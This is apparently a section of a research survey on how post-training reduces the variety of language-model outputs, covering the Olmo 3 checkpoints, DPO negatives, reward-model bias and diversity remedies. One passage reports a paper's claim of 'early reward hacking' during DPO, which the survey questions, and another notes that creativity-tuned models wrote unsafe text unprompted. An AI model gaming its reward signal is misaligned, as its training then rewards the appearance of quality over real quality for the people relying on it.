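None of these measures accounts for the quality of the outputs. Suppose one model writes sixteen different stories, of which three are readable, and another writes sixteen readable stories that share five plots. The first model is more diverse even though it offers fewer good plots. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only high-quality outputs and finds that preference tuning increases variety in code and creative writing, although it can reduce variety on measures that ignore quality.

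### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Early evidence suggested that diversity was lost during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from people's comparisons. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. But they found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Later studies reached different conclusions about which training stage was responsible. Some attributed repetitive stories to DPO, while others attributed repetitive reasoning to supervised fine-tuning.

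Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as well as the method. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released a copy of the model after each stage of training. They compared 13 of these checkpoints, each with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested values. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt, for 500 prompts on most tasks, and removed any written-out reasoning before measuring the answers.

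All the checkpoints descend from one base model, which was trained only to continue text. The Think line was first trained to imitate 2.3 million worked solutions by two related reasoning models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained to imitate 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources, then went through its own DPO and reinforcement learning. Six RL-Zero models were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

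According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen outputs for Think's DPO stage. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones, so they are natural negatives from a weaker model. Instruct used similar pairs without written-out reasoning, along with pairs from longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

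| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO accounts for 4 of the 66 points of diversity (6%) that Think lost before its small recovery, and 23 of the 66 (35%) that Instruct lost. Within this training sequence, the negatives caused at most those losses, and probably less, because the chosen outputs and the training objective also influenced the models during DPO.

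The loss might divide differently between fine-tuning and DPO if the training order changed. Fine-tuning left Think with little variety for DPO to remove. DPO removed 11% of what remained in Think and 37% in Instruct. Instruct's 38-point loss from fine-tuning is a net figure, because Instruct started from a model that had already lost 62 points and its broader data restored some of that variety. The contrast between DPO's 4-point loss in Think and 23-point loss in Instruct doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs, because the two lines also differ in fine-tuning data and starting point, and Karouzos and colleagues never changed the negatives alone.

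The embedding distances for six individual tasks in the Instruct line suggest that DPO did less harm where variety matters most.

| Task | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 0.239 | 0.218 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |
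| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |

DPO had its largest effects on summaries and on predicting a program's output, a task with one right answer. Four of the 15 tasks are open-ended: stories, general instructions, contested values and requests from real users. Fine-tuning removed an average of 56 points across those four, and DPO removed a further 10.

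Quality rose as variety fell. A judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the effective number of modes had dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6. *Olmo 3* reports that during Think's DPO stage, scores rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on a mathematics competition and from 67.8 to 75.1 on a coding benchmark, while instruction following dropped slightly. Negatives from a much weaker model thus improved reasoning but reduced variety by four points, which is the nearest available measurement of both effects together.

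The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety even though they were trained without a KL term. One likely reason, described earlier, is that an automatic checker rewards all correct answers equally. Another is that training changed these models less. They solved 50–61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think, and judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

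### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

A model becomes less varied when it stops making mistakes, and this loss of variety is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues separated it from narrowing among correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured embedding distance among all 16 outputs and then among only the correct ones. If tuning lowered the first distance by 0.20 and the second by 0.12, they would attribute 60% of the loss to narrowing among correct answers and the rest to the removal of wrong ones.

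On instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, 83% of the lost diversity came from correct answers becoming less varied. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. The loss was therefore mostly a loss of wrong answers on some tasks, but not on others. This split cannot be measured for stories and contested values, because no program can determine which of those outputs are correct.

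Even when the answers are right, narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. On school mathematics, this method raised the base model's score by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical. On questions that invite misconceptions, it lowered every model's score, since the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

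### Other models lost more at the DPO stage

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of diversity to DPO. Liu sampled ten answers to each factual question and measured the share of questions for which all ten fell into one cluster of meaning. In the Zephyr family, which used ordinary preference data, that share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. The average uncertainty per token fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO, so about 70% of the drop came with DPO.

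The count of single-cluster questions is a coarse measure because it leaves out questions whose answers shrink from five clusters to two. It also depends on the clustering method. For one heavily tuned model, 40% of questions had a single cluster when Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs, and 79% did when Liu used embeddings. Results also vary with the training recipe. Tülu 3, which went through DPO and reinforcement learning, had a single cluster for only 0.5% of questions.

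Requests for random choices give a purer test, because no answer is better than another. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A every time. But when asked to write out the probabilities in a single reply, it gave nearly exact ones.

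They then followed OLMo 2 through its training, scoring each checkpoint by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual probabilities. A model that always answered A in the example above would score 0.3. The average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The base model therefore already had more than half of the final error, and supervised fine-tuning and DPO added nearly equal amounts. An instruction-tuned Mistral model, whose developers describe no RLHF stage, also had more than twice its base model's error, so the problem doesn't require preference pairs.

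A model can fail at sampling by favoring an unlikely outcome, as well as by exaggerating the likeliest one. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 68%. "Heads" is probably the usual answer to such requests in text in general, and the model followed that pattern over the explicit instruction. Larger models did no better without special training.

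The table compares DPO's share of the loss, or of the added error, across the studies that measured every stage.

| Model | Measure | Source of the rejected outputs | DPO's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Embedding distance | A weaker model | 6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Embedding distance | A weaker model, plus answers that a GPT model judged worse | 35% |
| OLMo 2 | Error in random choices | Answers from many models that a judge model ranked lower | 44% |
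| Zephyr | Questions with one cluster | Ordinary preference data | 63% |

The shares rise as the pairs rely less on a single weaker model, but the measures, models and fine-tuning data all differ between rows, so this could easily be a coincidence. None of the four used corrupted negatives.

### Narrow data and data that broadens

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce variety. Skobelev and colleagues divided each model's collision probability by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people. On three opinion surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models they tested started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people's accepted solutions. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether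 they started above or below it.

Their analysis explains how fine-tuning on limited data can leave a model too diverse. Let p be the list of true probabilities and b the average error of the fitted model. The expected difference in collision probability is

variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p · b

Variance and ‖b‖² can only raise the collision probability, but 2 p · b can be negative. Suppose a model starts by giving the four good answers equally often and has hardly changed after training on a few examples. Then ‖b‖² is 0.115 and 2 p · b is −0.23. With almost no variance, the model's collision probability is about 0.25, compared with 0.365 for the reference writers, so the model is more varied than they are. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference in collision probability between model and data can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the data to the model, so a model that fits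 its data closely must be about as varied as the data.

Karouzos and colleagues favour the explanation that the Think line lost variety because it closely fit narrow data from two related teachers. As a check, they stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, and concluded that variety did not return. But on one set of news articles, variety in the final model's summaries, measured by embedding distance, rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The summaries also got much worse, so the added variety may only reflect bad output. Even so, the way a model answers seems to affect variety on some tasks.

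How often something occurs in the training data is a poor guide to how often a tuned model produces it. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using bare requests such as "Write a story." Eleven words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", accounted for the similarity among the stories, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them. The same was true of 3.8% of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, with 3.0% in the fine-tuning data, 8.0% among the chosen outputs for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

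The comparison is imperfect because many of the training stories answer specific requests, such as fan fiction about a named character, and a request without such details might produce lighthouses more often. A more serious problem is that Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the chosen stories, while DPO responds to the difference between the chosen and rejected stories. If the large Qwen model wrote about lighthouses much more often than the small one, training on the pairs would teach a model to write about them even though few stories contain them. Counting the same words in the rejected stories would test this.

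### Raters, judges and the objective

The training objective could turn a small preference into nearly uniform outputs even if the negatives contributed nothing. If a model uses one of the eleven words in 8% of its stories, a reward lead of only 0.45 for those stories would raise the share to 88% at the exact optimum with β = 0.1.

Banning a model's most common answers also fails to restore variety. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined stories from 20 models and found that two randomly chosen characters shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected from 14 equally likely names. Lists of banned names moved the concentration to other names. These results fit a general sharpening of the model's output better than a learned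 preference for a few particular answers, but they don't establish whether the training objective or narrow data caused the sharpening.

The human preference for predictable text, described earlier, could produce the initial lead in reward, and machine judges may add to it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) sorted pairs of responses by the difference in their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Nearly all the judges favoured the less surprising response, and several did so more strongly than people did. This held whether or not the judge had written the response, so a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own work may be a preference for probable text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) investigates whether the same preference explains the low marks that judges give to answers in less common languages.

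Newer evidence is less uniform. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them among the best available, and found that scores depended on how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models. The resemblance raised scores for some styles and lowered them for others, which a simple preference for probable text would not do. A linear correction that reduced length bias did not work well for style. Nik Khah and Bahreini's test of tuned judges, described earlier, found almost no added preference for predictable stories.

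The size of the model that wrote each output determined its label in Think's DPO pairs, so the labels can't have come from human or machine taste. Instruct's training did include judged pairs, and DPO removed more variety there, but Instruct also had more variety to lose. Even when reinforcement learning used a judge model to score open-ended chat, without a KL term, embedding distance among stories fell only from 0.225 to 0.202 in Instruct and from 0.205 to 0.199 in Think.

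### What the rejected outputs could add

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Diverse, not Short* (2025) both increase the variety of a model's outputs by changing how preference pairs are selected. The second uses a model's ordinary output as the rejected side and a more varied one as the chosen side, so rejecting unusual outputs could plausibly reduce variety.

A constant source of negatives brings a further risk. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature of style that is either present or absent, such as a bulleted list. If it appears in a fraction a of the chosen outputs and a fraction b of the rejected ones, a rule that looks only at this feature picks the chosen output with accuracy

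½ + ½ |a − b|

If lists appear in 90% of chosen outputs and 30% of rejected ones, guessing which output was chosen from the presence of a list alone is right 80% of the time. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't lower that figure, but using outputs from many models can, because the differences between models can cancel out.

Curci and colleagues derive the formula for outputs written independently, but it also holds for damaged copies, because the average difference between two yes-or-no features doesn't depend on whether the features are independent. If a corruption leaves the same trace in every rejected output and the trace never occurs in the chosen ones, the accuracy is 100%.

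Their experiments also challenge the earlier success with pairs from one stronger and one weaker model. They kept the prompts of an OLMo 2 preference dataset but replaced the answers with ones from fixed pairs of models. Training on the original data raised a small OLMo 2 model's average score by 4.80 points, while training on answers from the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. They attribute the failure to the model learning a generator's style. This might also make its answers less varied, but they measured only benchmark scores.

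The closest thing to a direct test is *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), which used DPO on medical exam questions, with a randomly chosen wrong option as the rejected answer. These wrong options were written for the exam, not made by corrupting the right answer. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO scored 8 points lower on a Phi-3 model and 14 points lower on a Qwen model, but 7 points higher on a small Llama model.

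In the two models that did worse, the training loss fell almost to zero around step 400 and then rose to a plateau, which the paper calls "early reward hacking followed by mode collapse". A loss curve can't establish that, because the fall shows only that the models had learned to separate the pairs, and the rise that they later separated them less confidently. Neither shows how varied their answers were. Each exam question also has only one correct option, so a model that always gave the same answer to a question could be right every time or wrong every time.

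## How can typicality be separated from quality in testing and training?

In most test pairs the better output is also the more common one, so a reward model that scored only typicality would usually pass. A test can separate the two by crossing them, so that each prompt has a common and an unusual good output, and a common and an unusual bad one. For the question of how salt-rising bread rises, the four outputs might be:

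| | Common | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Bacteria in the starter give off gas. | Bacteria in the starter give off mostly hydrogen. |
| Bad | Wild yeast gives off carbon dioxide. | Wild yeast gives off oxygen. |

Pairing each good output with each bad one gives four comparisons. The next table gives invented numbers for an imaginary reward model.

| Comparison | Share of an ordinary test (invented) | Accuracy (invented) |
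|---|---|---|
| Common good against unusual bad | 70% | 98% |
| Common good against common bad | 14% | 79% |
| Unusual good against unusual bad | 12% | 79% |
| Unusual good against common bad | 4% | 25% |

This model scores 90% overall, but it does worse than guessing when it compares an unusual good output with a common bad one. An ordinary test of 1,000 pairs would contain only 40 such pairs, so a developer has to collect them on purpose. The accuracies follow from the Bradley-Terry formula if being good adds 1.3 points to an output's score and being common adds 2.4. Comparing the two good outputs would reveal the milder form of the bias. This model would prefer the common one 92% of the time, while an unbiased model would prefer it about 50% of the time.

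The test needs quality labels that don't depend on typicality. A checker or a panel of experts is safer than casual ratings, since raters seem to prefer predictable text. The developer also has to specify the distribution used to measure typicality.

Some cells will stay empty unless somebody writes outputs to fill them, and a rewritten output may carry traces of the rewriting. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which tested whether reward models overvalue length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The test compares the two rewrites, so rewriting alone doesn't distinguish them. On 100 pairs per feature, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human raters more than half the time for vagueness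 and jargon, but only about 15% of the time for lists.

### Two cheaper checks

A developer can hide the prompt and check whether the reward model still picks the chosen outputs. If it does, something in the outputs alone reveals which ones were chosen. The developer can test the data in the same way by training a new classifier on only the outputs.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Distributional Discrepancies in Captions Improves Image-Text Alignment*, ran the second version on human captions and copies that GPT had altered. Using only the text, the classifier distinguished originals from copies with 75.9% accuracy. The copies were fluent and sensible, but GPT repeated certain substitutions, often changing giraffes to elephants and airplanes to boats. A similar classifier reached 69.0% on SugarCrepe, despite that benchmark's adversarial refinement.

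A reward model that scores well without the prompt doesn't necessarily prefer typical outputs, because some errors, such as "Yeast gives off oxygen," are detectable from the output alone. Hiding the prompt can reveal a preference for outputs that are common across all questions, but a low score doesn't rule out a preference for typical answers to a particular question, since the model may need the prompt to identify which answers are typical.

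A regression can detect this second kind of bias. The developer takes pairs of outputs that experts rate as equally good answers to the same prompt, and fits

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = a · ( log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x) ) + b · ( length₁ − length₂ ) + error

Here π is the distribution that defines typicality. If the outputs are equally good, a positive slope a means that the reward model scores the more probable one higher. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar regression on human ratings, but without the length term.

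A small slope can still matter. Suppose two equally good answers of 200 tokens differ in log-probability by 0.25 per token, or 50 in total. A slope of 0.02 gives the more probable answer a reward one point higher. At β = 0.1, optimising that reward multiplies the odds of producing that answer rather than the other by about 22,000.

### An experiment that would answer the main question

These checks concern reward models. To find out whether corrupted negatives make a language model's output more typical, an experimenter would have to train several copies of one model and vary only where the rejected outputs come from. Every run would use the same prompts and the same reference outputs as the chosen side. The rejected outputs could be:

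- copies damaged by a script
- copies into which a language model has written errors
- samples from a weaker model
- samples from the starting model that experts have confirmed to be worse

One more run would fine-tune on the reference outputs alone, with no negatives.

The quality gap has to match across the runs, because Geng and colleagues found that its size affects how much a model learns. Raters could score all the rejected outputs without knowing their source, and the experimenter could then select sets with the same spread of scores and lengths. Each run would need several values of β and several random seeds. Comparing models at the same KL divergence from the starting model would also be fair, since a model that moves further may lose more variety whatever negatives it was trained on.

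Some prompts should have answers with known frequencies. The experimenter could build a reference set in which four equally good answers appear 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time, then count how often each tuned model gives each answer. The formulas for ideal rewards can't predict the result, because realistic corruption turns good outputs into damaged ones but not the reverse. If the most common answer's share grew more in the runs with damaged copies than in the others, the corruption would be responsible. If it grew equally in all runs, the cause would be the objective or the chosen outputs. If fine-tuning alone had the same effect, negatives wouldn't be needed to explain it.

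People or checkers that did not help label the pairs should judge quality, and the experimenter should measure variety only among the good outputs. One measure of variety is not enough, because measures based on phrase counts and on embeddings can move in opposite directions, as Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3.

### Removing the cues from the pairs

Developers can make their pairs less revealing without waiting for that experiment. Li, Liu and colleagues used their text-only classifier as a filter. They split the captions into five parts, trained the classifier on four, and dropped the captions in the fifth that it labelled correctly with the most confidence. They repeated this for each part. After they removed 30% of the data, a new classifier was right only 56.4% of the time.

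LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes pictures and text as input, was fine-tuned to predict whether a caption matches a picture. The table compares training on all the captions, on the filtered set, and on a random subset of the same size as the filtered set.

| Test | Untuned | All captions | Random subset | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground (same words, different order) | 34.3 | 46.8 | 43.3 | 47.3 |
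| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 88.3 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| MagicBrush (pictures before and after an edit) | 82.6 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| COCO-T2I (human captions, generated pictures) | 84.5 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 84.9 |

The filtered set did best on all four, and the random subset shows that the smaller amount of data was not the reason. The last row is the most informative because people wrote all of its captions, so a model gains nothing there by recognising altered text. Training on unfiltered captions lowered the score on that row. Filtering prevented this drop but barely raised the score above the untuned model's. Removing more than about 40% of the data lowered performance on most tests, because too little remained.

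Filtering can't add missing pairs. Suppose the pairs in the invented test above were training data, and a filter removed 30% of them, all from the easiest row. The share of pairs that compare an unusual good output with a common bad one would rise only from 4% to about 6%.

Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, use likelihood to filter a test set rather than training data. They replace one object, attribute or relation in a caption and keep the altered copy only if a language model assigns it about the same probability as the original. They then balance the set until a plausibility scorer, a grammar scorer and the small language model GPT-2 each pick the correct caption only 48–50% of the time, while people still do so about 94% of the time.

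On this set, models must choose between two short statements, such as that the picture contains a sofa or that it contains a chair. Untuned CLIP scored 69.5%. NegCLIP and CE-CLIP, two versions fine-tuned on damaged captions, scored 72.8% and 72.6%. Their gains of about three points can't easily come from cues that the three text-only models detect, so training on corrupted negatives seems to have taught them something about pictures. CE-CLIP's gain on SugarCrepe was nearly twice as large, at 5.9 points. A larger language model might still find cues in the balanced set, as one did in SugarCrepe.

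### Matching how often words appear

Another approach prevents the cue from arising. In *HNC*, Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) use lists of the objects, attributes and relations in a picture to fill in a template such as "The bowl is white", then change one item. They sample each replacement according to how often it occurs in the original captions, so that the corrupted captions don't contain too many rare words. The replacement must make sense in the sentence and come from the same picture, so a model can't reject it merely because it isn't there.

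In the earlier four-answer example, random swaps gave A a lead of 2.3 points over D. If replacements are drawn in proportion to the answers' own frequencies, A turns into D in 300 of 6,000 pairs and D turns into A in about 158, so A's lead falls to 0.64, the logarithm of 300/158. The lead doesn't reach zero because a replacement must differ from the original, so the most common answer can never replace itself and appears too rarely among the corrupted copies.

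A text-only classifier was about 58% accurate under strict rules about which replacements make sense, and about 66% accurate under looser rules. Numbers remained a problem. For example, a living room usually has one sofa, so a caption that mentions three looks wrong even without the picture.

Dönmez and colleagues trained several models from 2019 and 2020 on the captions and tested them on 3,201 captions written by people. The score of one of them, VisualBERT, rose from 48.3%, about chance, to 67.9%. With the training set cut to the size of FOIL, an older collection of altered captions, it scored 58.6%, compared with 50.5% after training on FOIL itself. On VALSE, another group's benchmark, the full training set raised its score only from 48.4% to 54.4%. Much of what it learned was therefore specific to these kinds of caption.

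### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

Matching frequencies requires knowing which words to match. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes Crome, a method that doesn't require a list of irrelevant features. A language model names the attributes that should determine quality for a given question, such as accuracy or clarity. It then writes a worse version of a good answer and a better version of a poor one, changing one attribute at a time. Crome adds these pairs, half of which contain corrupted negatives in the usual sense, to a set of ordinary preference pairs.

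Crome also takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Both are now equally useless, so the pair counts as a tie. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

This penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. A reward model that gives extra points for length or polish therefore incurs a higher penalty, whichever answer gets those points.

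On RewardBench, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored 79.1% after ordinary training, 83.5% with the earlier method RRM, and 85.5% with Crome. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety questions. On difficult chat questions, Crome scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of harmless change, such as paraphrases and added punctuation.

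Every version trained with ties outperformed the version trained without them. Ties that used unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. For harmless changes, the best ties paired a chosen answer with a rejected answer that a language model had rewritten to match the chosen one's content. These pairs resemble the hard positives that helped with captions.

Ties on unrelated questions have the same weakness as hiding the prompt. A reward model could learn to give equal scores when neither answer fits the question, but still prefer the more common answer when both fit. The rewritten ties address that case more directly, but they depend on the language model to keep the content the same. None of Crome's published tests measures typicality or the variety of a tuned model's output.

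Bharadwaj and colleagues target features they already know to be a problem. They take ordinary preference pairs in which neither response shows the feature, and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to exaggerate it. They keep the original chosen response as the preferred one. This remedy again uses altered responses that always lose, so a model could learn from them to dislike GPT-4o's rewriting. The test described earlier guards against this, because both of its responses are rewrites.

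Further training on these pairs lowered the reward models' average disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores barely changed. The results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
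| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the last two results to overcorrection. The models had not favoured flattery or lists more than people did, so training against these features made the models favour them too little.

Rejecting different features can also have opposite effects on a model's preference for typical text. Vague statements are probably common in text at large, so rejecting them should weaken that preference. Rejecting jargon could strengthen it, because technical terms are rare, and could penalise the correct but improbable terms that a medical answer needs. Including pairs in which a precise technical answer beats a plain but wrong one would limit that risk.

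### Choosing outputs that are good and rare

Other methods tackle lost variety directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* introduces DivPO, which trains on the kind of pair that the invented reward model got wrong. For each prompt, the model in training writes several responses and a reward model scores them. DivPO forms one group from the responses near the top of the score range and another from those near the bottom. It uses the least probable response in the top group as the chosen output and the most probable response in the bottom group as the rejected one. All the rejected outputs are natural negatives. A setting ρ controls the width of the groups. At ρ = 0 the method is ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses, and at 50% every response is in one of the two groups.

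In one task, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model generated a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation. More than 10% of the first names were Astrid. Averaged over the three attributes, 24% of the model's valid answers were distinct. Training with DPO on freshly sampled responses cut this to 9%, while DivPO raised it to 54% with a similar quality score. Every valid answer earned the same reward, so DivPO's training pairs often marked an answer as rejected only because it was common. Those labels would be wrong if they were meant to indicate quality, but the aim here was variety.

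DivPO's best-known result comes from a narrower task than its wording suggests. The model listed five words for a story with a given title, and diversity meant the number of distinct words. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's output was 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but its quality was 6.4% lower. When an untuned Llama wrote one-paragraph stories from DivPO's lists, they contained 15% more distinct words than stories written from DPO's lists, and their quality score was 2% lower. The same reward model selected the training pairs and measured quality, which favours both methods over the untuned model.

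Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, keep the pairs as they are and change how much each one counts. They multiply a pair's DPO loss by

w(y⁺) = λ₁ · diversity + λ₂ · novelty + λ₃ · surprise + λ₄ · quality

where all four scores belong to the chosen output and the λs set their importance. Diversity is the output's average distance in meaning from the other chosen outputs for the prompt. Surprise rises as the output's probability under a separate language model falls.

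By the earlier algebra, counting each pair w(y⁺) times multiplies the evidence that u beats v by w(u)/w(v), which adds log w(y) to the ideal reward. With symmetric damage the reward becomes log( p(y) · w(y) ), so a weight of 1/p(y) would cancel the preference for common outputs exactly. A surprise score also counters this preference by giving rarer outputs more weight. But Ismayilzada and colleagues rescale their scores to between 0 and 1, and they use natural negatives, which are people's responses to creativity tests that were rated less creative than the chosen response.

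The training used 42,058 such pairs. Each weight raised the feature it was meant to raise, and adding the quality weight reduced the effect. Plain DPO on the same pairs already produced more novel, varied and surprising output than GPT-4o, so the choice of data accounted for part of the gain. In 320 blind comparisons on a sentence-completion task with only four prompts, people found the version with weights for diversity, novelty and surprise more creative than plain DPO and GPT-4o. The tuned models also seemed more likely to write unsafe or toxic text, even when nobody had asked for it. This may be because the training data included tests of malevolent creativity, but an output can also be unusual because other writers had good reason to avoid it.

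Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, take some candidates from the untuned base model, which gives a wider range of answers. The tuned model rewrites these candidates, and a filter then checks them for safety and instruction-following. The rewriting should also make it harder for DPO to learn to distinguish responses by which model wrote them rather than by the answers they give.

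Olmo 3 lost most of its variety before any preference pairs were used, so better pairs could have saved only part of it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) addresses the loss of variety in supervised fine-tuning by using annotations to anchor the meaning of outputs. For stories by a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in semantic diversity between the fine-tuned and base models.

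### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Users can recover some variety without any training by asking a model for five responses, each with its probability. Zhang and colleagues call this verbalized sampling. They argue that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. For "Tell me a joke about coffee," that reply is one particular joke, but for a request for five jokes with probabilities, it is a range of jokes. Direct requests to name a US state kept producing California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

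In poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of direct requests. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and human ratings rose by 25.7%. Larger models benefited more. Asking for responses with a probability below 10%, or below an even lower threshold, increased diversity further. Asking for too many responses at once lowered their quality.

Part of any such gain comes from asking for a list, since a model can avoid repeating a joke it has just written. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared their method with a plain request for five jokes, and report that adding probabilities gave more variety. The result implies that a tuned model keeps much of its variety but doesn't show it in response to ordinary requests. It doesn't identify what caused the narrowing, because the method would work the same way whether the cause was raters,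 corrupted negatives or a small β. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) treats the method as a way to gather varied candidates for preference training, from which a method such as DivPO could then select.

All these gains depend on how researchers measured variety. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, argues that researchers have judged most of the remedies by word counts and embeddings. It finds that story openings and the rise and fall of emotional tone still lose their variety in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. A model tuned to use rarer words could therefore give every villain a different name and still begin each story in the same way. The paper's preliminary explanation for the collapse is that training amplifies preferences implicit in the data.
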